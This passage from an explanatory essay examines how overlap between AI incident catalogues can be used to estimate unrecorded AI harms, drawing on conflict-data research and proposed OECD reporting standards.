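where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two catalogues, *m* is the number of cases in both, and *N* is the estimated total. The two catalogues have 290 different cases between them (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 cases are missing from both.

The formula assumes that a case in one catalogue is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Catalogues that rely on the news break this assumption badly. Imagine that AI causes 1,000 harms in a year and journalists report 200 of them. Two catalogues each find half of the reported harms, independently of each other, so each has 100 cases and they share about 50. The formula gives

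100 × 100 / 50 = 200

An estimate based on the overlap between two news-based catalogues covers only the harms that were in the news. If journalists missed 800 other harms, those would not affect the calculation, because neither catalogue could have found them. Shared sources make the two catalogues look more complete than they are, and the estimate of all harms is too low. The OECD expects media reports to cover only a small subset of all incidents, according to its *AI Incidents* page.

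Other problems can push the estimate up. If the software fails to recognise that two entries describe the same crash, *m* is too small and *N* is too large. The estimate is also too large if one catalogue covers mainly English news and the other mainly Chinese news, because the two would share few cases even if each were nearly complete in its own language.

The best second list would come from a source other than the news. Researchers could compare the self-driving crashes in the AI Incident Database with the reports that US regulators collect, or the database's cases of AI-invented legal citations with those found by searching court records. From each comparison, they could estimate what share of one kind of failure reaches the database. They couldn't apply that share to other kinds, because a crash on a public street is much easier to notice than a biased loan decision.

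### Lessons from records of war

Researchers who study wars have faced these problems for longer, because many of their datasets also come from news reports. Two of the best known are the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event dataset and the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED). Uppsala's dataset includes only violent events that killed at least one person, while ACLED also records protests and violence that killed nobody. That difference alone can make their totals for a country differ greatly, so researchers have to narrow both datasets to the same kind of event before comparing them. *Integrating Conflict Event Data* (Donnay et al., 2019) describes software that matches events across several such datasets by time, place and type.

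Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013) also compared Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths mainly from press reports, with independent US military records published by WikiLeaks. Events that killed many people were far more likely to appear in both than events that killed one person. An overlap estimate that treated all events alike would therefore have missed many of the small ones. Similarly, AI catalogues probably miss one person's wrongly refused benefit more often than a fatal crash.

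In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Nils Weidmann compared news-based data on Afghanistan with military records. He found that violence was more likely to reach the news in places with mobile phone coverage. Someone who used only the news could have concluded that phones made an area more violent, when part of the apparent effect was that phones made violence easier to report. A new app for sharing chatbot conversations could similarly increase the number of recorded chatbot failures by making them easier to report.

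Military records have their own gaps and biases, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a news report is right. The comparison is still useful because errors in military records have different causes from errors in newspapers. For most kinds of AI harm, no such second record is public yet.

### One standard or several taxonomies?

If every catalogue used the same definitions and the same form, people could combine their counts much more easily. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes shared definitions, and its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes a common form with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries can adapt them to their own laws and decide which incidents to cover. That flexibility makes governments more likely to adopt the standard, but two countries could both follow it and still produce counts that aren't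 comparable.

The need for a standard is growing. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities depending on the type of system. Mengesha and colleagues note that these authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports.

A single compulsory taxonomy would be a mistake. Lawyers and engineers need different classes for the same mistranslation, and nobody has yet tested which classes best predict anything about new cases. A standard adopted now could preserve poor classes for decades. It could also hide new kinds of harm, because people filling in a form tend to choose from the options listed.

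Catalogues can avoid most of this conflict by standardising which facts they record and leaving classification open. Each entry could list the date and place of the event, the system involved, the number of people harmed, the language of the sources and the date an editor added the entry. It should also indicate whether it represents one event, a group of similar events or a general warning. Different groups could then apply their own taxonomies to the same entries, as MIT already does with the AI Incident Database.

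The most useful addition would be a field for the case's entry number in other catalogues. Editors often come across another catalogue's entry while researching a case, so recording its number would take little effort, and anyone could then calculate the overlap without relying on software to match the articles. Editors can't measure exposure, such as how many conversations a chatbot had last year, but regulators could require companies to publish that figure along with their incident reports.

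Any new standard will also interrupt existing trends in the counts, so editors should apply the old and new rules side by side for a while, as they should when they switch language models.
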